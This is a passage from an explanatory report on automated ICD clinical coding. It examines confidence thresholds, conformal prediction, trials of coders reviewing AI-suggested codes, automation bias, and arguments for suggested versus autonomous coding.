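The system's confidence was the similarity between the diagnosis and the reference text for the chosen code. Ning's team tested it on 16,330 diagnoses that professional coders at a Beijing hospital had coded:

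| Confidence | Share of diagnoses | F1 | What happens to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.875 | 79.44% | 97.43% | The system records it directly |
| 0.875 or below | 20.56% | 69.11% | A coder verifies or replaces it |

If F1 is treated as roughly the share of diagnoses coded correctly, the system would have made about 330 errors in the 12,970 or so diagnoses it handled alone and about 1,040 in the other 3,360. Reviewing a fifth of the diagnoses would have caught about three quarters of the errors.

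Ning and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the threshold, so they seem to have chosen it on the same diagnoses they used to test it. This makes the figures optimistic, though probably only slightly, because they fitted just one number to thousands of cases. A larger uncertainty is whether the threshold of 0.875 would work at another hospital, where doctors may write differently.

Both systems worked on individual diagnoses rather than whole records. They could leave a doubtful diagnosis to a person, but could not detect a condition that nobody had entered in the list.

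### Using a language model's uncertainty

A more recent system, ALIGN, gets its confidence from a language model. Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, tested it on short terms from 22 immunology trials that needed either drug codes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification or medical-history codes from the MedDRA terminology. The study did not include ICD codes, but the task is similar to coding a short diagnosis.

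ALIGN collects candidate codes by searching the code descriptions and asking a language model for suggestions. Another model removes candidates whose official description does not fit the term. The remaining codes become the options of a multiple-choice question, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The probability of each option's letter is a score for that code, and the spread of these probabilities gives the uncertainty, or entropy:

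H = −Σ p log p

ALIGN sends the terms with the highest entropy to people for review. With three options, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39 (using natural logarithms), while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 1.09.

With GPT-4o-mini, ALIGN got 72–73% of the most detailed ATC codes right. In a simulation, sending the most uncertain 30% of terms to people raised accuracy to about 90%. However, Seedat and colleagues assumed that people would code all of these terms correctly, so ALIGN must have got about 60 of the other 70 terms in every 100 right, or 86%. An error rate of 14% is far too high for codes that nobody checks. If people coded only 80% of their terms correctly, overall accuracy would be about 84%.

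Entropy did help to choose the right cases, since sending a random 30% to perfect coders would have raised overall accuracy to only about 81%.

### Whether the Danish model could automate half the work

The Danish model's codes exactly matched the human codes for 54.6% of records, and Edin and colleagues conclude that the model could automate about half of all cases. They describe the exact match rate as the share of cases that could be coded without review, although in one passage they add "with human review".

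The match rate does not support this conclusion, because the researchers could identify the matching records only after people had coded all of them. To save this work, a hospital would need to know in advance which records could safely go without manual coding.

Suppose the hospital accepted half of the model's results without review. If it chose them at random, about 45% of the accepted records would differ from what a coder would have recorded. If it chose them using a perfect confidence score, none would. The model's overall match rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show where between 0% and 45% the real error rate would be. Sorting the records by confidence would have shown this, but Edin and colleagues did not do so.

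The 54.6% match rate also applies only to three-character codes. For the most detailed codes, the rate was 33.2%. The model for the detailed codes was trained on one million patients instead of 1.8 million, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the three-character model still matched 52.0% of records when trained on one million.

Under-coding makes the match rate even harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.1, the model flagged 25,529 possible cases of hypertension that staff had not coded. The team reviewed 50 of them, and 37 explicitly mentioned the condition. When such a case scored below the ordinary threshold, both the model and the coder omitted the code, so the record could count as an exact match. Accepting it without review would preserve the omission. In other records, the model probably found a real diagnosis that the coder had missed, and this counted as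 a mismatch.

### What evidence would justify automation

To show that it can safely code some records without review, a hospital would have to sort records by a confidence score calculated before anyone saw the human codes, then report the error rate for each share of records coded automatically. It should choose the threshold on one set of records and test it on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds two rules: the system does not qualify for unattended use if no threshold meets the error limits, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

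*RadAnnotate* (2026) uses a small version of this design for software that labels findings in radiology reports. The researchers chose thresholds on 256 sentences and tested them on 255 others. For one category, raising the threshold reduced the share handled automatically from 98.8% to 64.6% and increased precision from 0.927 to 0.978. Recall at the higher threshold was only 0.764, and a hospital that looked only at precision would overlook the missed findings.

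The test also has to be large enough to support the promised error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need a random sample of 299 accepted records with no errors, or 473 with only one. Experts should check these records for missing codes as well as wrong ones, because the original codes may have the same omissions as the model's. The hospital also needs separate results for each specialty, since the Danish model's accuracy varied so much between them.

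### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of codes that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, and the scores do not have to be calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the usual version, split conformal prediction. For diagnoses that each have one correct code, it works like this:

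1. The hospital sets aside coded entries that the classifier did not see in training, for example 99 of them.
2. For each entry, it subtracts the score of the correct code from 1. The result, called the nonconformity score, is high when the classifier gave the correct code a low score.
3. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.82.
4. For a new entry, it includes every code whose nonconformity score is at most 0.82, which means every code with a classifier score of at least 0.18.

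More generally, with n held-out entries and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 entries and α = 0.1, this is position 90.

The method relies on the new entry coming from the same source as the held-out ones, so that their order carries no information (exchangeability). When the new entry's nonconformity score is ranked with the 99 held-out scores, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct code.

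Suppose the classifier gives "carpal tunnel syndrome" a score of 0.55 for G56.00 (unspecified side), 0.24 for G56.01 (right), 0.19 for G56.02 (left) and 0.02 for G56.03 (both). The set contains the first three codes. An entry with one code at 0.93 and all others near zero gets a set containing only that code. A poor classifier can have the same 90% guarantee as a good one, but it needs longer sets.

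Long sets are hard to use, but the ICD hierarchy can help shorten them. Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, developed a method that can return a few broad categories instead of many detailed labels. For the carpal tunnel entry, such a method could return G56.0, which covers all four codes. A coder would then know that only the side was in doubt, but the hospital could not bill G56.0.

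### Why a set of one code is not automatically safe

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal propose that the system decide a case alone if the set contains exactly one answer and send it to a person if the set contains several or none. An empty set means no answer fits well, which can happen with an unusual case.

However, the 90% guarantee holds on average across all sets, so the error rate among single-code sets can be higher than 10%. Suppose 60 of every 100 entries get a single code and are not reviewed, while the other 40 get several codes. The guarantee allows ten of the 100 sets to miss the correct code. If all ten are among the 60 unreviewed entries, about 17% of the automatically assigned codes will be wrong.

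Choosing only confident cases breaks exchangeability, because the chosen cases are no longer comparable with all the held-out ones. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) apply the same selection rule to the held-out cases and the new case, then calculate the cut-off from the selected held-out cases alone, so the guarantee applies to the accepted cases. To limit the average error to 1%, the hospital needs at least 99 accepted held-out cases, and more if the classifier made any mistakes on them.

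The exact version of this method must recalculate the thresholds for each new case. A faster version reuses them and gives a somewhat different guarantee, which holds with high probability. Xu, Guo and Wei report that both versions met their targets on two benchmark datasets. A hospital would still have to test either version on its own diagnosis text.

### Several codes per record

When a diagnosis has several correct codes, the predicted set may contain only some of them. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, can limit the average share of correct codes that the set misses. If the set for "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN" contains three of the four reference codes, its missed share is 0.25. Lowering the threshold can add codes but not remove them, so the missed share cannot rise.

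The hospital calculates the missed share for each of n held-out records and adds the results together. It then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies:

(sum of missed shares + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 records and α = 0.1, the sum can be at most 99. Suppose the results are:

| Threshold | Sum of missed shares | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 | No |
| 0.2 | 190 | No |
| 0.1 | 96 | Yes |
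| 0.05 | 61 | Yes |

The hospital would choose 0.1, because 0.05 would make the lists longer than necessary. The lists for new records from the same source would then omit at most 10% of the correct codes on average, though some lists could still omit half. If the hospital cares more about complete lists, it can score each record as 1 if any code is missing and 0 otherwise.

This suits pre-selection, where a person can reject the wrong codes. It does not guarantee precision, so the lists may contain many wrong codes. Using the same method to limit the share of wrong codes is harder, because the method needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, and that share does not always fall.

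Another approach is to set a separate cut-off for each condition. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) does this for 11 conditions that can occur together, with a target of 90% for each. But meeting the target for each condition does not make the complete result 90% reliable. If four independent decisions were each right 90% of the time, all four would be right only 66% of the time.

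There is little evidence on ICD coding itself. *THCM-CAL* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to sets of ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and the sets contained about 90% of the correct codes, as intended. However, the system predicted the codes of a patient's next hospital stay from earlier visits, which is a different and much harder task than coding a text that describes the current diagnoses. The 20 highest-ranked codes included only 33% of the correct ones on MIMIC-III and 46% on MIMIC-IV, so a set with 90% of them would need far more than 20 codes.

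According to the paper, the conformal step also improves the rankings. On MIMIC-IV, precision at 10 was 28.8% with it and 25.4% without it. A single cut-off cannot change the order of the codes, so the improvement must have another cause. The study shows that the method can reach its target on hospital data, but not that its lists would be short enough for a clinical coder to use.

### Limits of the guarantee

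Hullman and colleagues warn that people often misread the guarantee as applying to an individual case. It holds only on average, over many new cases and over the possible choices of held-out data. The chance that a set contains the right code may be well below 90% for a vague entry and above 90% for a clear one.

Rare codes can do especially badly. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal describe how a system that aims to include the right answer in its set for 90% of cases can do so for 96% of common cases but under 1% of rare ones. In their tests on 15 two-class datasets from areas such as fraud detection and medicine, using a separate cut-off for each class increased the share of rare cases whose set contained the right answer by 61.7 percentage points on average.

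This remedy is much harder to apply to thousands of ICD codes. A separate 90% guarantee for each code requires at least nine held-out examples of that code. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite cut-off, so the code has to appear in every set. Most codes would have fewer than nine, just as they have too few examples for separate thresholds. If a hospital pooled related rare codes, the guarantee would apply to the group and not to each code in it.

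The guarantee can also fail when a system moves to a new hospital or the coding rules change, because new records are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. Some newer methods adjust the cut-off when recent sets miss too many correct answers. To use them, a hospital would have to keep coding some records by hand, including some that the system would otherwise handle alone.

Like calibration, the guarantee is relative to the reference codes, so it can apply to the patients' actual conditions only if the codes in the held-out records have been carefully checked.

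### How people might use a set of codes

A conformal set does not show which of its codes is most likely to be right. Hullman and colleagues contrast this with a calibrated probability, which a person can combine directly with how serious different errors are. With a set, the person has to decide how to choose, perhaps by taking the most familiar code or by looking for evidence against each code in turn. The guarantee covers the set, so it does not show how often either method will lead to the correct code.

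People may still benefit from seeing fewer options. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal cite work by Straitouri and colleagues in which narrowing experts' choices with conformal sets improved the joint performance of people and software. Those results do not show whether this would happen in ICD coding, where a coder can search the whole code list and often needs several codes. A hospital could test this by giving coders either a conformal set or an ordinary list of five codes for the same entries, then comparing their final codes and coding times. Showing the scores next to the codes would restore some of the information that a plain set leaves out.

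## Trials in which people review suggested codes

Only a few trials have measured what clinical coders do with a list of suggested codes. In most, coders had suggestions for some records but not others, and the researchers compared coding times and final codes. Suggestions saved time in some trials and improved accuracy in others. These trials did not measure how often reviewers catch a wrong suggestion.

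### The Easy-ICD trial

Easy-ICD is a Norwegian web tool that suggests codes for discharge summaries. Chomutare and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested it with professional coders, nurses and physicians from Norway and Sweden. Some of the researchers had also developed the tool. It was trained on 81,089 Swedish discharge summaries and suggests only codes from the chapter on digestive diseases, which begin with K. For each note, a language model suggests five codes and a separate matching program suggests two. These sometimes overlap, so the tool shows five to seven codes in total.

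Each participant coded 20 Swedish notes in one sitting, ten longer ones followed by ten shorter ones. One group saw suggested codes only for the shorter notes, and the other only for the longer notes. The researchers invited more than 100 coders. Seventeen enrolled and 15 provided complete data, which gave 300 coded notes.

| | Longer notes (average 307 words) | Shorter notes (average 166 words) |
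|---|---|---|
| First group (9 people) | No suggestions: median 270 s, 62% correct | Suggestions: median 119 s, 70% correct |
| Second group (6 people) | Suggestions: median 121.5 s, 67% correct | No suggestions: median 101.5 s, 60% correct |

On the longer notes, Chomutare and colleagues estimated that suggestions typically saved 123 seconds (95% confidence interval 81 to 164), or 46% of the median time without suggestions. On the shorter notes, people with suggestions were about 11 seconds slower, but the confidence interval ran from 34 seconds slower to 8 seconds faster, so there was no clear effect.

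Accuracy was higher with suggestions on both kinds of note, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the shorter notes, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 26. Across all notes, participants got 103 of 150 right with suggestions and 92 of 150 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison of times has a weakness, because different people coded the longer notes with and without suggestions. Six of the nine people who coded them without suggestions were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had suggestions, and Norwegians probably read Swedish notes more slowly than Swedes do. The mostly Norwegian group was slower on the longer notes and also on the shorter ones, which it coded with suggestions.

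Chomutare and colleagues conclude that the tool helps more with longer text. That is plausible, but the trial cannot rule out that suggestions save the same percentage of time on shorter notes as on longer ones. The four medians fit this explanation exactly if suggestions saved 27% of the time and the first group took 61% longer than the second.

The 300 notes also provide less information than 300 independent notes would, because a slow coder tends to be slow on every note. If the times for one coder's notes had a correlation of 0.2, the 150 longer notes would provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones (150 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The researchers treated the notes as independent, so the intervals are too narrow.

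One senior Swedish coder set the reference codes and could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. There were only ten notes of each length, so one doubtful reference code could change a group's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The tool was also trained on Swedish coders' work, so it may have led Norwegian participants to follow Swedish coding habits. That would have raised their measured accuracy, because the reference codes also came from a Swedish coder.

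### From short notes to diagnosis text

Even the shorter notes were much longer than a typical diagnosis text. *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.74 words per diagnosis in Chinese hospital records. Reading so short an entry takes almost no time, so a list of suggested codes can save only the time it takes to find the code. It would save little on "HTN", because experienced coders know I10 by heart, and more on rare or oddly worded diagnoses.

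The Easy-ICD trial gives no direct evidence about diagnosis text. If its result for shorter notes is right, large time savings on short entries are unlikely. Accuracy could still improve, for example if the list of suggested codes reminds a coder of a more specific one.

Coders may also need evidence from elsewhere in the record when an entry is short. You et al. argue that diagnosis names and summaries alone do not give enough detail for coding Chinese records. Their system finds candidate codes for each diagnosis, then searches the rest of the record for sentences that support each part of the code, such as the cause or the site. It recommends a code with this evidence. In a simulated coding task, coders worked faster and more accurately with the system.

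### Coding time in routine hospital work

The largest trial took place at a medical centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, between October and December 2024. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, randomly rotated certified coding specialists each week between coding manually and coding with help from one of three AI models. HAN was an older neural network that highlights key terms in the text, while PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral were language models trained on biomedical text. The coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model provided it.

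Eleven coders enrolled, but one who was close to retirement refused to use the AI interface and withdrew. The researchers could analyse 10,688 discharge summaries coded by the other ten. Coding was faster with each of the three models than without AI, to a statistically significant degree (p < 0.001 for each). With so many summaries, even a small saving could reach significance, and the paper gives the savings in seconds only in a bar chart.

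| Model | F1 on the trial's summaries | Rank by time saved | Rank by satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.53 | 1 | 2 |
| BioMistral | 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the version | 2 | 1 |
| HAN | 0.22 | 3 | 3 |

The most accurate model did not save the most time. HAN found only about one in six of the correct codes, and two thirds of its suggestions were wrong, yet coders were faster with it than without AI. The hospital may have used a better version of HAN than the one the researchers scored. If it did not, something besides HAN's suggestions probably contributed to the time saved.

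One possible explanation is the timing of the coding. If coders had spent equal time on all four ways of working throughout the trial, about 75% of summaries each month would have had AI help. The actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Because much of the manual coding took place early and much of the assisted coding late, any general speeding up over the autumn would look like an effect of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week and that the workload or staffing may have changed. The trial also ended before the rotation was complete because of a nationwide switch to a new version of ICD-10-CM.

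The coders gave 1,947 satisfaction ratings. Coders with less than ten years of experience were less satisfied than those with more, although Dai and colleagues had expected the opposite. They propose that experienced coders can use the suggested codes to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge the suggestions. They call these results exploratory, and with only ten coders, one or two people could account for the difference.

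### Whether the final codes improve

Dai and colleagues write that coding time fell while accuracy remained high, but the accuracy figures in their main text are for the models, not for coders with and without help. The reference codes also seem to come from the trial itself. If so, a coder who accepted a wrong suggestion would have made the model look more accurate.

An earlier Taiwanese study, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021), did compare the final codes. Nine coders worked on 60 discharge notes from a hospital in New Taipei City. The most experienced coder provided the reference codes. The other eight worked in four groups. Each group coded ten cases without suggestions and later coded five different cases with codes suggested by a neural network.

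The median of the coders' F1 scores rose from 0.832 to 0.922, a statistically significant increase. The median time per case was almost the same, at 5 minutes 39 seconds without suggestions and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. Six coders improved and two got slightly worse. The two coders who started with the lowest F1 scores gained the most, going from 0.65 to 0.89 and from 0.77 to 0.98.

This is encouraging, but the second set of cases may have been easier. Each coder also had only five cases in the second part, too few for a reliable individual score, and coders who do badly on one set tend to do better on the next even without help. The coders do not seem to have just copied the suggestions, since the network's own F1 was only 0.715, but that figure comes from another hospital's records, so the comparison is rough.

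Reviewers may have a lot to correct. Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, examined 2,632 records from the Kaohsiung hospital in early 2023, when it used an earlier HAN model:

| Result of comparing the model's codes with the coder's | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All codes correct | 437 | 17% |
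| Main diagnosis correct, at least one error in the others | 1,308 | 50% |
| Main diagnosis missing | 743 | 28% |
| All codes wrong | 144 | 5% |

About five in six records needed at least one correction. The coders saw the model's output before choosing the final codes, so any wrong code they accepted counts as correct in the comparison.

### When the reviewer's decision is the only check

The same problem affects a system that Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China, put into daily use. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which uses regular expressions, search patterns that match several wordings of the same diagnosis. For example, "hypertension|HTN" matches either term. The hospital's engineers and coders wrote the patterns by hand for 950 common codes. The program assigns a code when a diagnosis matches exactly one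 pattern, and coders then check every code.

This is one of the few systems in routine use that works on short diagnosis texts. In two seven-month test periods, its precision was 89% and 88%, and its recall was 24% and 28%. Recall was low partly because the hospital used more than 8,000 codes. The program also ran only twice a day, and the coders continued to code by hand in between.

Zhou and colleagues report that automatic coding was nearly 100 times faster than manual coding. This compares the program's running time with a person's coding time and leaves out the time needed to review the program's codes. Suppose a coder needs 20 seconds to assign a code and 5 seconds to check one. If the program correctly supplies 28 of every 100 codes, the coder saves 15 seconds on each of those, or 420 of the 2,000 seconds needed to assign all 100 by hand. That is about a fifth, and slightly less after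 subtracting the time spent rejecting wrong codes.

The coders rejected 17,313 of about 153,000 automatic codes (11%), but nobody counted the wrong codes they accepted. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether anyone can establish a gold standard for the review. Without one, the program's precision looks higher when reviewers are less careful.

A Belgian study used reviewers to settle disagreements between people and software. *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, a 2026 poster by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, compared the codes of professional coders with those of a commercial system, Solventum 360, for 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège. The two sets of codes led to the same payment group for 10,312 stays, or 56%.

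Belgian hospital funding depends on both the payment group and the severity of the patient's illness. Heirman and colleagues selected 2,563 stays in which the software's codes gave a higher severity, and 25 professional coders checked whether the diagnoses were real or invented. Many were clinically valid, but the poster gives no percentage. The researchers estimate that the additional diagnoses would increase the hospital capacity justified by patients' needs by 15%, or 7.67 beds. A Dutch version, *Impact van AI-Ondersteunde Codering op Casemix op Personeelsbestaffing*, limits the 15% to selected stays and adds that the software had trouble identifying the main diagnosis.

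The review supports the Danish and Dutch findings that coders miss real diagnoses. But it covered only stays where the software's codes raised the severity, so it excluded those where the software lowered the severity by omitting a serious diagnosis. The reviewers may also have been more willing to accept the codes because they would bring their hospital more money.

Heirman and colleagues conclude that software alone codes unreliably, people alone code incompletely, and a combination works best. Their data support the first two points better than the third. To test the combination, they would have needed to compare the final codes of coders who used the software with those of coders who did not.

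### Wrong codes accepted and missing codes overlooked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on computer advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not point it out.

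Commission and omission errors can both happen with "NSTEMI, DM2 w CKD, HTN". At a threshold of 0.5, the example classifier suggested I21.4, E11.22, I10 and N18.9. A coder who keeps I10 makes a commission error. A coder who removes I10 but does not add I12.9 makes an omission error, despite having reviewed every suggestion correctly.

Omission errors matter most for codes that the system can never suggest. Dai and colleagues trained their models on records from 2019 to 2021 that did not include Z86.16, the code for a personal history of COVID-19. Coders in the trial still assigned this code, so they did not rely entirely on the models, although they may have assigned it in some cases during their weeks of manual coding.

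If the hospital later retrains its system on the reviewed codes, the new model can also learn the errors that reviewers missed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A hospital therefore cannot apply an error rate measured on another task to coding.

### Experiments with wrong advice in other tasks

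The best-known medical experiment is about mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists placed 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, which express how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

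| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly misled even very experienced radiologists. The size of the effect is less certain because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading. Some of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

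The percentages also do not apply to ICD coding. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the AI was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Coding also differs from reading a mammogram because a coder can often check a suggestion against the written diagnosis and the official rules, whereas a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image.

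The form of the advice matters too. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment saw a single suggested category, which was usually right. A coder who sees seven suggested codes for a note that needs one or two has to reject most of them, which may keep the coder alert. A system that fills in one code per diagnosis and is right 95% of the time is more like the mammography experiment, and coders may miss its rare errors more easily.

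Sánchez also describes an experiment on omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A suggestion list that omits a correct code creates a similar situation, but the experiment was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

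Wrong advice has less effect in some settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment in 7% of cases, but overall performance improved. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram in a quarter of cases.

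Training does not reliably prevent people from following wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

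Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. For coding, showing probabilities would work only if they were calibrated, since an overconfident score could make the problem worse.

### What a trial would have to measure

No published experiment appears to have given clinical coders deliberately wrong ICD suggestions and counted how many they accepted. Such an experiment would be practical. In *An online experiment to assess bias in professional medical coding* (2019), researchers sent clinical scenarios to members of a US coding organization to test whether patients' characteristics affected the coding. A similar study could add suggested codes, some of them deliberately wrong.

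A trial would need a comparison group of coders who see no suggestions, because some people make the same mistake unprompted. Suppose 40% of coders record I10 for the heart attack entry when the list suggests it, and 25% do so without a list. The suggestion then accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points. To measure omission errors, the researchers would remove a correct code such as N18.9 from some lists and compare how often coders record it when they see those lists and when they see no list.

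The trial also has to score the system's codes before anyone reviews them. In the following invented example, a system suggests one code for each of 1,000 entries:

| System's code | Entries | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 855 |
| Wrong | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 905 |

The reviewers corrected half of the system's errors but replaced 45 correct codes with wrong ones, so the review raised accuracy only from 90% to 90.5%. If coders without suggestions were right 80% of the time, an ordinary comparison of coders with and without the system would show a gain of 10.5 percentage points, almost all of it due to the system rather than the review.

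In general, let s be the system's accuracy, a the share of its correct codes that reviewers keep, and b the share of its wrong codes that they correct. Accuracy after review is:

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Review improves on the system only if (1 − s) × b is greater than s × (1 − a), where s is the system's accuracy, a is the share of correct codes that reviewers keep, and b is the share of errors they correct. As the system's accuracy rises, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct codes that they might wrongly change. At 99% accuracy, reviewers who correct half of the errors must keep more than 99.49% of the correct codes to raise accuracy.

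People can fail to benefit from a system that is more accurate than they are. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That task involved open-ended reasoning rather than checking codes, but the result shows why researchers should also measure how the system performs alone.

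The reference codes should come from several experts who have not seen the suggestions. Experts who have seen them may share the reviewers' bias, and the trial will then undercount errors. The experts also have to accept every defensible code, because otherwise the trial will count differences in coding style as review errors.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people probably check more carefully when they often find mistakes. The trial therefore has to be large. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, 1,000 reviews include only 20 errors. If coders caught 16 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If they caught 160 of 200 errors in 10,000 reviews, the interval would narrow to roughly 74% to 85%, or somewhat wider after allowing for differences between coders. In live work, the hospital would also have to remove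 any missed planted errors before sending the bills.

Easy-ICD logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but the published results do not include these figures. Comparing such a log with reliable reference codes would show which wrong codes people accept and whether they accept more of them late in the day or further down the list. The recorded time should include both the review and any later corrections.

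A long trial should also include some entries without suggestions, to check whether coders get worse at working alone. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months may explain the drop. A coding trial could avoid this uncertainty by randomly assigning some coders to work without AI throughout, then testing both groups at the end on the same entries without suggestions.

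## Arguments for suggesting codes and for assigning them autonomously

No trial has shown how often reviewers catch wrong ICD suggestions, so the choice between pre-selection and autonomous coding depends partly on argument. Each position rests on several claims, some much better supported than others.

### The case for pre-selection

The teams of Gan, Gomes and Chomutare all favour software that helps a person choose the codes. The position needs four claims to hold:

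- Software makes too many errors to work unattended.
- A reviewer removes more errors than the suggestions introduce.
- The review costs less than the errors it prevents.
- A person has to answer for the code.

The claim about error rates is well supported for whole hospital stays, where even the best published models often get at least one code wrong. But these error rates are averages over all records, and a hospital can start by automating the easiest records, as the Mayo Clinic did with entries that matched frequent earlier entries. High average error rates are a good reason not to automate all coding, but they do not rule out automating some of it.

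It is less certain that a reviewer removes more errors than the suggestions introduce. Suggestions improved coders' accuracy in the New Taipei study, but the choice between pre-selection and autonomy depends on whether reviewed codes are better than the software's own, and the coding trials did not test this. It is hard to assume that reviewed codes are better, because the physicians who used GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, although their task was quite different from coding.

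The more accurate the software, the more it costs to find each error by review. Suppose checking a code costs $1 in wages and reviewers catch half of the errors. If 5% of the codes are wrong, 100 checks cost $100 and catch 2.5 errors, or $40 per error. If 1% are wrong, each error caught costs $200. Either price is low for a diagnosis that adds thousands of dollars to a hospital bill, but probably too high for a code that affects neither payment nor treatment.

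Hospitals and insurers both say that a person should answer for the result. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls human validation "essential to ensuring coding integrity". The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, takes a similar position on its members' use of AI to review claims. Its data science chief, Luke Chalker, told CNBC that a clinician reviews every clinical denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

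A hospital can be accountable for its codes without having someone look at every record. It is responsible for the bills it sends, whether a coder or a program chose the codes, and it can meet that responsibility by testing the software, auditing samples and repaying overcharges. Having a named coder approve each record may not protect the hospital much from errors if that coder clicks through hundreds of suggestions a day.

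### The case for autonomous coding

Vendors are the most obvious advocates of autonomous coding, but some researchers, including Edin's and Ning's teams, also see a place for it. Their case also has four parts: human coders make mistakes too, reviewers can come to approve codes without checking them, software can identify the records it can code safely, and waiting for a person has drawbacks.

Human coders make so many errors that it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from software. But a program repeats the same mistake in every record that triggers it, whereas fifty coders have different habits and make different mistakes. A hospital can correct the program's mistake everywhere at once, which it can't do with the habits of fifty people. To discover the mistake, though, it needs someone to check the codes.

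If reviewers approve everything, the final codes are exactly as accurate as the software's. The hospital then pays for a check it does not get, and later readers of the record believe that a person verified the codes. The mammography experiment makes this worry credible. One reply is that the hospital should improve the review instead of abolishing it, for example by having coders write down the main diagnosis before they see any suggestions. Even a tired coder may notice a pregnancy code in a man's record, although a simple software rule would catch that too.

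There is still little evidence that software can pick out a subset of records that is safe to code autonomously, and a subset that is safe this year may not be safe after the next annual code update. Automation may also save less time than the share of records it handles suggests. If the software codes the easiest half of the records, and these take 5 minutes each while the others take 15, it saves only a quarter of the coding time.

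If 1,000 patients leave a hospital each week and its coders can handle only 950 records, a backlog of 2,600 records builds up in a year, and the hospital cannot bill for those stays or complete its statistics. Suggested codes would stop the backlog from growing if they raised the coders' output by just over 5%. Old archives that nobody will ever pay coders to read will realistically have either unreviewed codes or none. However, a wrong code is harder to notice than a missing one. A hospital that uses unreviewed codes can mark them as provisional so that researchers can leave them out.

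### What vendors sell and who has tested it

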